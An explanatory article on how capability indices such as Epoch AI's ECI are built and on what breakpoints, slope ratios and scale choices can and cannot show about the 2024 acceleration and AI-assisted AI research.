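# What slope changes in frontier AI capability trends do and do not show

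## What a change of slope is, and the questions asked of it

A capability index combines an AI model's results on many tests into a single score. Researchers plot the best score so far against the date on which each record-setting model appeared, and the steepness of the line is a rough gauge of how fast AI is advancing. In 2026 the line for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became steeper. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview attributed the change to the work of human researchers. In November, METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI itself was causing most of the acceleration then under way at the company.

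The two judgments cover different months, so both could be right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings that way: the pace may have picked up for a mixture of reasons, while AI is probably the main reason it has stayed high. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

### Training and testing a language model

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) predicts each next fragment of a vast quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the correct fragments a little more probable. Anthropic pretrained Claude Mythos Preview on text from the public internet, public and private datasets, and the output of other models. Pretraining produces a base model, which is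 good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant.

A large part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method suits problems whose answers a computer can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests. Developers also rely on it for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024.

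A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and well specified, and a computer can score the result. METR also estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It uses these estimates to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated success rate. The newsletter Understanding AI gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

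The frontier consists of the models that scored higher than every earlier one when they appeared, and it depends on whose models count. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in November 2025 on the public index of the research group Epoch AI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.06 six days earlier, so the Claude model is not on the industry's frontier, but it is on Anthropic's own because the company's previous best was 146.93.

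### Slope, breakpoint and level jump

The slope of a frontier is the number of index points it gains per year. A hypothetical developer releases a record-setting model every six months. In both rows below, its scores rise by 10 points a year for two years and then depart from that trend.

| Months since first release | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of slope | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
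| Level jump | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 120 | 130 | 135 | 140 |

In the upper row, the slope rises from 10 to 20 points a year at month 24. That month is the breakpoint, the date at which a fitted trend changes from one slope to another. The slope ratio, which is the later slope divided by the earlier one, is 2. The lower row shows a level jump, in which the month-30 model scores 5 points above the old path and the old slope then resumes. The two rows are still identical at month 30, so nobody could tell from the scores at that point whether the slope had changed or the level had jumped.

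An analyst looking for a change of slope will find one in the lower row too, because of the jump. The best-fitting straight line through months 24 to 42 rises by 13 points a year, which gives a slope ratio of 1.3. Moving the breakpoint to month 30 lowers the ratio to about 0.9, because the jump then counts towards the earlier slope. Real series are noisier and can contain both a jump and a change of slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a one-off jump for reasoning models, as well as a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted a single breakpoint in April 2024 and found a 90 percent faster rise after it, a slope ratio of 1.9.

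### Four separate claims

People who point to a steeper line may mean any of four things, and each needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it.

1. The index rose faster. The evidence here is scores and dates alone. There is room to argue about the breakpoint, the choice of models and the error bars on each score, but not about much else.
2. Capability rose faster. This adds that the scores track what models can do on work outside the tests. An index can climb while that work improves at the old rate, for instance if developers train harder on the sort of problem that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, and those three lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and where developers have concentrated their efforts. The fourth measure allows a model five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools.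 It showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of results on it from before reasoning models.
3. AI assistance caused the faster rise. This adds a comparison with something nobody observed: how fast the same company would have advanced with the same staff and computers but without AI help. Anthropic makes the distinction in its system card. The company wants to isolate the model's own contribution, because the overall pace also depends on headcount, tools and compute.
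4. The effect feeds on itself. AI help might double the pace once and leave it there. The further claim is that the better models which result give more help than their predecessors gave, so that the pace keeps rising.

Anthropic uses its index partly to rule out AI-driven acceleration. The company reasons that if the line had not steepened at all, it could be fairly sure that AI was not speeding up progress. But the line could stay straight even if AI were speeding up progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate, because ideas become harder to find. If the same is true of AI, growing help from AI could go entirely into offsetting that difficulty.

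### What can steepen the line

AI assistance is one candidate among several. Models write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, so researchers may get through more work in a week. The others are these:

- More training compute. Developers have bought more of it every year, so the old slope already includes that growth, and only faster growth than before would steepen the line. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the quantity of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.
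- A new training method. Heavier reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of answering and long written reasoning all spread within the same few months of 2024. Epoch AI does not try to separate their effects.
- Several years of human research arriving at once. Teams can work on separate improvements for a long time before one model combines them. A single release of this sort produces a level jump, and a lasting change of slope would need a steady supply. Anthropic's April explanation is closest to this one.
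- A larger model tier. OpenAI released GPT-5 and two smaller versions, mini and nano, on the same day in August 2025, and on Epoch AI's index the full model stands almost 9 points above the smallest. A developer that adds a bigger size at the top of its range can rise above its old trend without doing research any faster.
- A change in the benchmarks, or in which models the chart includes.

The last item, the choice of tasks and models, is easy to underrate. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, roughly doubling the number that take a person eight hours or more, and observed that the trend in time horizon was "somewhat sensitive to task composition". The mix of tasks may also explain why Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's public one diverge. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's has more coding and more agentic tasks (ones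 in which a model acts over many steps), while the upper end of Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models to the chart raised the company's slope ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The causes also overlap. If a model writes most of the code for a new training method, the gain could be credited to the method or to AI assistance. Growth in compute is also hard to attribute, because better models bring in revenue that developers spend on chips. Any figure for the share of an acceleration that AI caused depends on how the analyst counts such cases.

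### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. Cunningham and colleagues trace the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine with superhuman intelligence could design even better machines and so cause an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" from 2001 onwards.

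People use the term "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. According to a note by METR (2026), some apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, some only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only to progress that runs with full autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the third sense, in which a system can design and develop its own successor without people, and Anthropic adds that it has not reached that point. In the loosest sense, AI has had feedback loops for a long time. Saying that recursive self-improvement "has begun" therefore conveys little unless the speaker defines the term.

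A speed-up can stay constant or compound, and the difference matters when reading a trend line. Suppose AI help doubles the invented developer's pace once. The slope rises from 10 to 20 points a year and stays there. If each year's models instead double the pace again, the yearly gains are 10, 20, 40 and 80 points. The two cases have the same totals through the first year after the breakpoint.

Cunningham and colleagues put the condition for compounding in terms of algorithmic efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the training compute that a given level of capability requires. They ask by what percentage the rate of improvement, dA/dt, rises when A itself rises by 1 percent, with the number of researchers and the amount of compute held fixed. Call that percentage E. If E is constant, dA/dt is proportional to A^E, and the growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, is proportional to A^(E−1). So when A doubles:

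- with E = 0.5, the growth rate falls to about 71 percent of its former value, and progress gradually fizzles out;
- with E = 1, the growth rate does not change;
- with E = 1.5, the growth rate rises to about 141 percent of its former value.

Only a value of E above 1 gives "self-sustaining acceleration", in which capabilities advance faster and faster without any growth in staff or compute. AI assistance raises E because better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find further improvements. But it may not raise E above 1. In that case, the growth rate still declines even though AI is helping to improve AI, unless more staff or compute makes up the difference.

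E can also change over time, so a year of compounding is weak evidence about the next year. AI may be good at improving one part of the training process and poor at improving another, in which case progress speeds up and then stalls because of the part that lags. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves half of the possible efficiency, AI can at most double it.

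Cotra argues that sustaining even a constant speed-up takes increasing AI help, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. To keep progress at twice its former pace, AI has to multiply researchers' work by a larger and larger factor. The frontier's slope ratio could therefore stay at 2 while AI assistance grows rapidly.

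### Senses of general intelligence

Whether a steeper line is a sign of general intelligence depends on what "general intelligence" means. In psychology, it is a common factor behind test results that explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In AI, it can mean competence at many kinds of task, including kinds that training did not target. The usual sense in "artificial general intelligence" is more demanding and requires a system to match skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers instead mean the ability to learn an unfamiliar skill from little experience.

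AI could speed up its own development without being general in the more demanding senses, because this feedback loop depends on skill at finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which progress in that narrow skill accelerates but progress in the abilities that matter to the wider economy does not.

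## How a capability index is built and what its units mean

Epoch AI's public index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic's internal index is a version of it. Such an index is useful because single benchmarks quickly saturate, meaning that they stop separating the leading models. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 92 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and 1 percent on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of mock competition problems. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 91 percent on OTIS Mock AIME. GSM8K was therefore close to saturation before models made much progress on the harder test, so neither benchmark can measure the full improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

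*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that combines such tests into one scale. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers co-wrote the paper.

### From a table of scores to one number per model

A capability index is built from a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four in five cells were empty. Epoch AI had run some of the tests itself and collected the other results from outside sources. The researchers dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such a model gives little information about how the benchmarks relate to one another.

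They then assumed that a single formula produces every score in the table:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's steepness. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Models far below that point all score close to 0, and models far above it all score close to 100. The steepness sets the width of the range in between, where scores can distinguish models. α is high when the questions are about equally hard, so that scores rise quickly over a narrow range of capability, and low when a mix of easy and hard questions makes scores rise gradually.

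A computer estimates 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 steepnesses together, adjusting them to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values. The fit uses no release dates or training compute figures, so any trend over time in the results comes from the scores.

The approach resembles item response theory, which examiners use to estimate a candidate's ability and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one item, since results for individual questions are often unavailable. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count about twice as much in the fit, even though no model's answers had changed.

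### A worked example

Suppose there are two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, and three models. Model R has never taken Easy.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 73% | 12% |
| Model Q | 88% | 50% |
| Model R | no score | 88% |

The scale needs a starting point, so we set Easy's difficulty to 0 and its steepness to 1. Rearranging the formula for a score s gives ln(s / (1 − s)) = α × (C − D), and for Easy the right-hand side is just C. P's score of 73 percent therefore gives it a capability of 1, and Q's score of 88 percent gives it a capability of 2.

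P and Q also took Hard, so Hard can be placed on the same scale. Q scored 50 percent, so Hard's difficulty equals Q's capability, 2. P's score of 12 percent corresponds to −2, and P's capability is one unit below Hard's difficulty, so the steepness is 2. R's score of 88 percent on Hard corresponds to +2. Dividing by the steepness puts R one unit above Hard's difficulty, at 3. The formula then predicts that R's missing score on Easy is σ(3), or 95 percent.

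The steps from P to Q and from Q to R are both one unit. On Hard, each step raises the score by 38 percentage points. On Easy, the first raises it by 15 points and the second by only 7, because Q gets few of Easy's questions wrong, which leaves R little room to improve.

Real scores don't fit the index exactly. In the data published with Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, Llama 2-13B and the small coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B have nearly the same index value, 105 and 104, but they score 34 and 66 percent on GSM8K. The capability values are fitted to keep such errors small overall, so a model that is unusually good at one kind of task gets a value between those that its best and worst results would suggest.

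### Fixing the scale and estimating the error

Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving every steepness. The zero point and unit size can therefore be chosen freely. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI stretched and shifted the scale so that these two models score 130 and 150, which makes one of the paper's units about 24 index points.

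A slope of 14 points a year therefore has no meaning by itself, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The ratio of the slopes before and after a breakpoint is safer to use, because stretching the scale threefold would triple both slopes and leave their ratio the same.

A model's published score can also shift slightly even when nobody has retested it, because every new result enters the joint fit.

To express the uncertainty in a model's estimated capability, Ho and colleagues moved the estimate away from its fitted value until the total error of the fit had grown by 5 percent, and drew the error bar to that distance. The bar shows how tightly the scores constrain the estimate, but the 5 percent threshold is arbitrary and does not correspond to a probability. Epoch AI has also used resampling to estimate the uncertainty in the benchmark scores that a given index value predicts. It draws a new set of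 results at random from the actual ones, refits everything, repeats this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 90 percent of the predictions.

In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of each capability. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Epoch AI had scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September, before the switch. A week after it, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. The 8-point difference could reflect the change in method as well as a difference between the models, so a fair comparison takes both scores from the same fit.

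Even a single method can produce more than one result. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) extends the Bayesian version to four separate abilities and compares models with groups of people. Four of its ten runs converged on a second solution, which shifted the dates when models are forecast to overtake some of those groups by a few months to years.

### How the choice of axis can create a bend

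Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability*, arguing that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale. On an interval scale, one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. Saying that progress has sped up requires such a scale.

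In the worked example, the step from Q to R equals the step from P to Q because a rise from 50 to 88 percent covers the same distance on the logistic curve's capability axis as a rise from 12 to 50 percent. A different S-shaped curve that approaches 100 percent more slowly would widen R's lead over Q but keep the models in the same order.

Rescaling an index can add a bend to a trend or remove one, even if the rescaling keeps the scores in the same order. The table shows two hypothetical developers, each on two scales.

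| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, index | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
| Developer A, time horizon in hours | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Developer B, index | 130 | 140 | 150 | 170 | 190 |
| Developer B, distances above 150 halved | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |

Developer A's index rises in a straight line. The second row converts the same models' scores into time horizons, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb from the launch of the ECI that 5 points correspond to one doubling. A's time horizon grows by 15 hours in the first two years and by 240 hours in the next two, a slope ratio of 16. Developer B's index has a breakpoint at year 2, with a slope ratio of 2, but halving the distances between scores above 150 makes the breakpoint disappear.

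Benchmark scores alone cannot rule out halving those distances. If the S-curves of the harder benchmarks changed shape to match, the new scale would predict every score exactly as well as the old one. The only reason to prefer the original scale is the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted or stretched. Lewis doubts this holds for tests as different as chess puzzles, science questions and long coding tasks. School examiners face a similar problem when they link the tests of successive year groups into one scale. Children's progress can seem to speed up or slow down with age, depending on the method the examiners choose.

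Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many test multi-step reasoning, where the newest models are strongest. The formula can account for steeper benchmarks, but only if the shared curve is right. Lewis suggests that the change in benchmarks could explain some of the acceleration the index shows in 2024.

#### The case for taking the units seriously

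The ECI's results have been mostly regular, whereas a badly warped scale should produce irregular ones. Frontier models' scores rose along a roughly straight line for long stretches, even though the fit does not use dates. A sudden bend after such a stretch is a sign that something changed in the models or the tests.

The index also correlates with METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60 percent of the models that had both measures, and checked it on the rest. The line accounted for 85 percent of the variation (an R² of 0.85). Single benchmarks generally fit less well, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 with enough data. On the fitted line, the frontier's average gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a time horizon that doubles about every four months.

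The formula also predicts scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues tested this with ten rounds of cross-validation, each time hiding part of the data, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the hidden scores. They reported an R² of 0.86, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. A version with straight lines instead of S-curves did equally well.

This evidence supports the ranking and the broad trend better than it supports the size of the units. A rescaled index with curves adjusted to match would make the same predictions, so accurate predictions cannot show that the units are the right size. The index agrees with the logarithm of time horizons, and plotting the logarithm instead of the hours is itself a choice of axis. The two measures are also less independent than they look, because METR fits a logistic curve too. Its suite has short software actions at the easy end and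 mostly longer programming tasks after that. Lewis thinks the longer tasks separate models more sharply. If so, the time horizon would grow faster as models moved from the short actions to the longer tasks, even if underlying progress were constant.

Training compute offers another check, with mixed results. Within a family of models that share a training recipe, each tenfold increase in compute should raise capability by a fixed amount. The rise is about 0.46 units for Meta's Llama 2 family and about 0.28 for the later Llama 3.1 family. The later recipe may have gained less from extra compute, or each unit may represent a larger gain in capability at Llama 3.1's level on the scale. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and trust the Llama 3.1 figure less.

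Some comparisons avoid the scale problem. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity (one whose files anybody can download) had matched the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. That lag is the time between two dates at the same level, so rescaling doesn't change it. An analyst could also compare how long two companies took to get from one given level to another. These comparisons can't show whether the industry's frontier has sped up, because the frontier passes each level only once. To call its latest year twice as fast as the previous one, an analyst has to compare a gain near the top of the scale with a gain lower down.

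Lewis compares AI measurement today to the early days of thermometers, when mercury and alcohol thermometers gave slightly different readings because neither liquid expands perfectly evenly. Physicists eventually found a theory of temperature that let them work out which readings to correct. AI has no such theory so far. Lewis recommends arguing about specific questions with specific evidence where possible, and considers economic indicators the least bad summary of AI as a whole.

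### Why the newest models are the hardest to place

A bend at the end of a trend depends on the latest few models, and their estimates are usually the least secure.

*A benchmark is a sensor* compares benchmarks to measuring instruments. A thousand questions of equal difficulty measure a narrow range of capability precisely, while a thousand questions of mixed difficulty measure a wide range less precisely. A benchmark also loses precision as it saturates, meaning as scores approach 100 percent. Under the logistic formula, if chance in answering the questions is the only source of error, the estimate of a model's capability is 2.3 times as uncertain at a score of 95 percent as at 50 percent, and 5 times as uncertain at 99 percent.

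A perfect score is worse still, because the curve reaches 100 percent only at infinite capability. An analyst can clip the score to a slightly lower value, but the capability estimate then depends on the value chosen. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, clipping to 99 percent puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while clipping to 99.9 percent puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) identified this as a weakness of the new version of Epoch's index in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The problem is likely to grow as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

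When a difficult benchmark is new, almost every model scores near zero. The curve is flat there, so the scores give the fit little information about the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues suspect that the fit overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. In the worked example, R's position depends entirely on Hard. If later results lowered the difficulty of Hard from 2 to 1.5, R would drop from 3 to 2.5 even though its answers had not changed. P and Q would move less because their positions also depend on their scores on Easy.

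#### Which benchmarks count

The choice of benchmarks can decide which model ranks first. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI also publishes indices for single fields, and Fable led the one for software engineering with 167, against 164 for Astra. A general index with more coding tests would have narrowed Astra's lead or put Fable ahead.

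Ho and colleagues tested how much the overall trend depends on the selection of benchmarks by dropping some at random and refitting, 100 times. The median slope was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set, and 95 percent of the slopes lay between 0.43 and 0.64. This is reassuring about the long-run pace. But in practice new benchmarks arrive together and resemble one another, which random omissions do not reproduce. A steady average slope is also weak evidence about whether a change in slope would still appear with different benchmarks.

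#### Training aimed at the tests

Developers can also train for the benchmarks. To check for this, Ho and colleagues divided recent benchmarks into those on which at least one of eight AI companies had published a result and those on which none had. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to between two and three months of progress at the average pace. Random splits of the benchmarks also produced a difference of this size fairly often, so the researchers found no significant evidence of gaming.

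The test is weak because it compares groups of only 9 and 10 benchmarks. It also treats publishing a benchmark score as a sign of training for that benchmark, and it would miss any training that raised scores on both groups. For a slope change, the amount of inflation matters less than whether it is growing. If every model's score were 3 points too high, the line would be 3 points too high but have the same slope. Inflation steepens the line only if it raises newer models' scores more than it raised older models' scores.

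#### Missing scores

Epoch AI gives a model a general score once it has four benchmark results. The choice of results can affect the score, since developers may publish the flattering ones. To counter this, Epoch AI runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. It also tests frontier models first, so smaller models have more missing results, according to a reply to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Still, a new frontier model may have only a handful of results at first, with the rest added over the following weeks. Its first index value is therefore provisional, as is any change in slope that depends on it.

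### How soon an acceleration would show

Ho and colleagues also used simulated data, in which they knew when progress sped up, to test how long it would take to notice the change. A typical run had 600 models spread over ten years and 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily. From 2027 on, the models' capability rose two, four or eight times as fast as before. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discarded scores near 0 or 100 percent.

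They then hid the true capabilities and applied the ECI method to the scores. A program fitted two straight lines and the breakpoint between them to the estimated frontier, and recorded an acceleration if the slope ratio exceeded a set threshold.

When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the program detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Larger accelerations were not much easier to detect. Noise had a far greater effect. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27 percent quicker when every model sped up than when only a quarter did.

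When the researchers ran the same program on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely reported an acceleration in 38 percent of cases on average, with a range of 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. At the average rate, a reported acceleration can multiply the odds of a real one by at most 2.6, so a 20 percent probability beforehand would rise to at most about 40 percent. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation.

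Real conditions are also less favourable than the simulated ones. The simulated scores came from the same logistic formula that the program later fitted to them, so the test could not reveal a distorted scale. Scores were missing only at random. The simulations included changes of slope but no level jumps, although a jump can look like a slope change at first. They also had 600 models over ten years, or about 15 every three months. A single company might release one or two in that time, so the two-to-three-month figure does not apply to a company's own frontier.

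## Public benchmark trends and the acceleration of 2024

Frontier scores on the ECI, Epoch AI's public index, began rising faster in 2024. Using scores from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI measured a slope of 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after it. The ratio of the unrounded slopes is 1.85. The growth rate of METR's time horizons, measured as the slope on a logarithmic axis, also increased, but later and by less, rising 40 percent in October 2024. The longest time horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-2 (November 2019) to o1-preview (September 2024) and about every four months from o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), based on the endpoints of each period.

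### Fitting a breakpoint

Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the frontier:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here y is the index value, t is the date and T is the breakpoint. Before T, the last term is zero and the line rises by b points a year. After T, it rises by b + c points a year. The two segments meet at T, so the line can change slope there but cannot jump. Epoch AI tried 5,000 values of T. For each, it found the a, b and c that gave the smallest sum of squared errors, and it kept the T with the smallest sum overall.

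A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, since setting c to zero gives the straight line. Analysts therefore penalise a line for each extra fitted number, and two standard methods are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). Both start from n × ln(S), where n is the number of data points and S is the sum of squared errors. AIC adds 2 for every fitted number and BIC adds ln(n), which is 2.8 for the 17 models on Epoch AI's frontier. Analysts prefer the line with the lower total.

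The straight line has two fitted parameters and the bent line has four. To score better, the bent line must lower n × ln(S), where S is the sum of squared errors, by more than 4 on AIC and by more than 5.7 on BIC. It lowers n × ln(S) by about 9, which corresponds to a sum of squared errors about 40 percent smaller. Epoch AI converts the margins above these thresholds into evidence ratios in favour of the bend of 13.5 to 1 on AIC and 5.7 to 1 on BIC. When it resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better 90 percent of the time on AIC and about 80 percent on BIC.

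These ratios probably overstate the evidence for a bend. The penalty treats T like any other fitted number, but searching 5,000 dates gives many chances to find a bend in random scatter.

The date of the break is even less certain. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the breakpoint and from 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio. These intervals are wide mainly because few models set records in the years before the break. Four of the six records before April 2024 date from December 2021 to March 2022. The other two are GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024. No model set a record in the eleven months between those two, so the scores give little evidence of where in that gap a bend might belong. The earliest scores are also imprecise. DeepMind's Gopher, the first model in the series, has a score of 104 with an error bar from 82 to 110.

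### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's first analysis compared the bent line only with a straight one. A smooth curve that steepens all the time could also beat a straight line, without any breakpoint. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore compared eight curves on four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- a mathematics index, which Epoch AI built from individual questions in tests such as OTIS Mock AIME and the much harder FrontierMath
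- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

The mathematics and WeirdML indices use the same kind of logistic formula as the ECI, applied to single questions instead of whole benchmarks.

Epoch AI also built each series in four ways. The usual version included only models that set a record on release. A second included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two had a value for every day, one by carrying the latest record forward and the other by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. The straight-line version guards against mistaking the extra data points from more frequent releases for faster progress. The main conclusions were the same for all four versions.

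| Curve | Pace of progress it assumes |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant |
| Two separate lines | Constant for reasoning models and for other models, at different rates |
| Bent line | Changes at most once, and only if BIC favours a breakpoint |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
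| Hyperbola | Rises without limit, so that the score becomes infinite on a particular date |

Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they forecast later scores. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured the errors on later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. It chose the error over the following six months as its main criterion before running the test. A flexible curve that follows random scatter does badly on this test, so no separate penalty for flexibility is necessary. Epoch AI then left out single observations, or blocks of the daily data, to see whether the best curve changed.

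Across the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index, the two separate lines forecast best overall, but on any one measure several of the steepening curves did about as well. The test therefore supports an acceleration but does not determine its shape. Two straight lines imply that reasoning models will keep improving at a constant rate, while a hyperbola implies explosive growth.

A single straight line gave the best forecasts on WeirdML V2. The benchmark tests coding with few attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of coding. If so, the acceleration of 2024 was partly confined to the skills that developers trained hardest. But there are so few early WeirdML scores that a real change in slope could easily go unnoticed.

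### Two lines instead of one bend

Epoch AI later refitted the two lines using scores available on 1 September 2026. The frontier for reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

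A single trend line with a bend suggests that progress in general sped up at one moment. Separate trend lines for two kinds of model suggest that the older kind kept improving at its old rate, while the new kind started higher and improved faster.

Because of this difference, a breakpoint in April might be expected even if reasoning models caused the whole change. Epoch AI's entire 90 percent interval for the break ends 24 days before the first reasoning models came out, but a line that cannot jump has to start climbing early to reach scores that jumped. Extended backwards, the line for reasoning models meets the line for other models in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model.

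The scores of the other models suggest that something did change earlier, though. These are some of the records among non-reasoning models:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |

The record rose by 0.3 points in the first year or so and by 11 points in the second. The slope of 6 points a year averages a near standstill and a pace not far below that of the reasoning models. Some of the faster rise came before September 2024. METR's results show a similar early gain, with the longest time horizon rising from 8.6 minutes for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

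The standstill depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which has a 90 percent interval from 121 to 130. If the true value is near 121, the gain in the first year was almost 6 points and the trend among non-reasoning models steepened much less. Most likely, progress picked up somewhat in the first half of 2024, and reasoning models then added a jump and a lasting increase in slope. There are too few scores, and they are too imprecise, to determine how much each contributed.

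### Possible causes

#### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

Some developers have released both a reasoning model and a closely related model without long written reasoning, which allows a more direct comparison than the trend lines do. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and, less than a month later, R1, a reasoning model built on the same pretrained network. R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, against 133.1 for V3, although Epoch AI estimates that R1's total training compute was only about 18 percent higher. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B. The "Thinking" version scored 144.8 and the "Instruct" version 139.0.

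These gaps of about 7 and 6 points are larger than the 4.7-point jump between Epoch AI's two lines, so reasoning could account for the whole jump. Reasoning alone does not explain why reasoning models then improved at more than twice the old rate.

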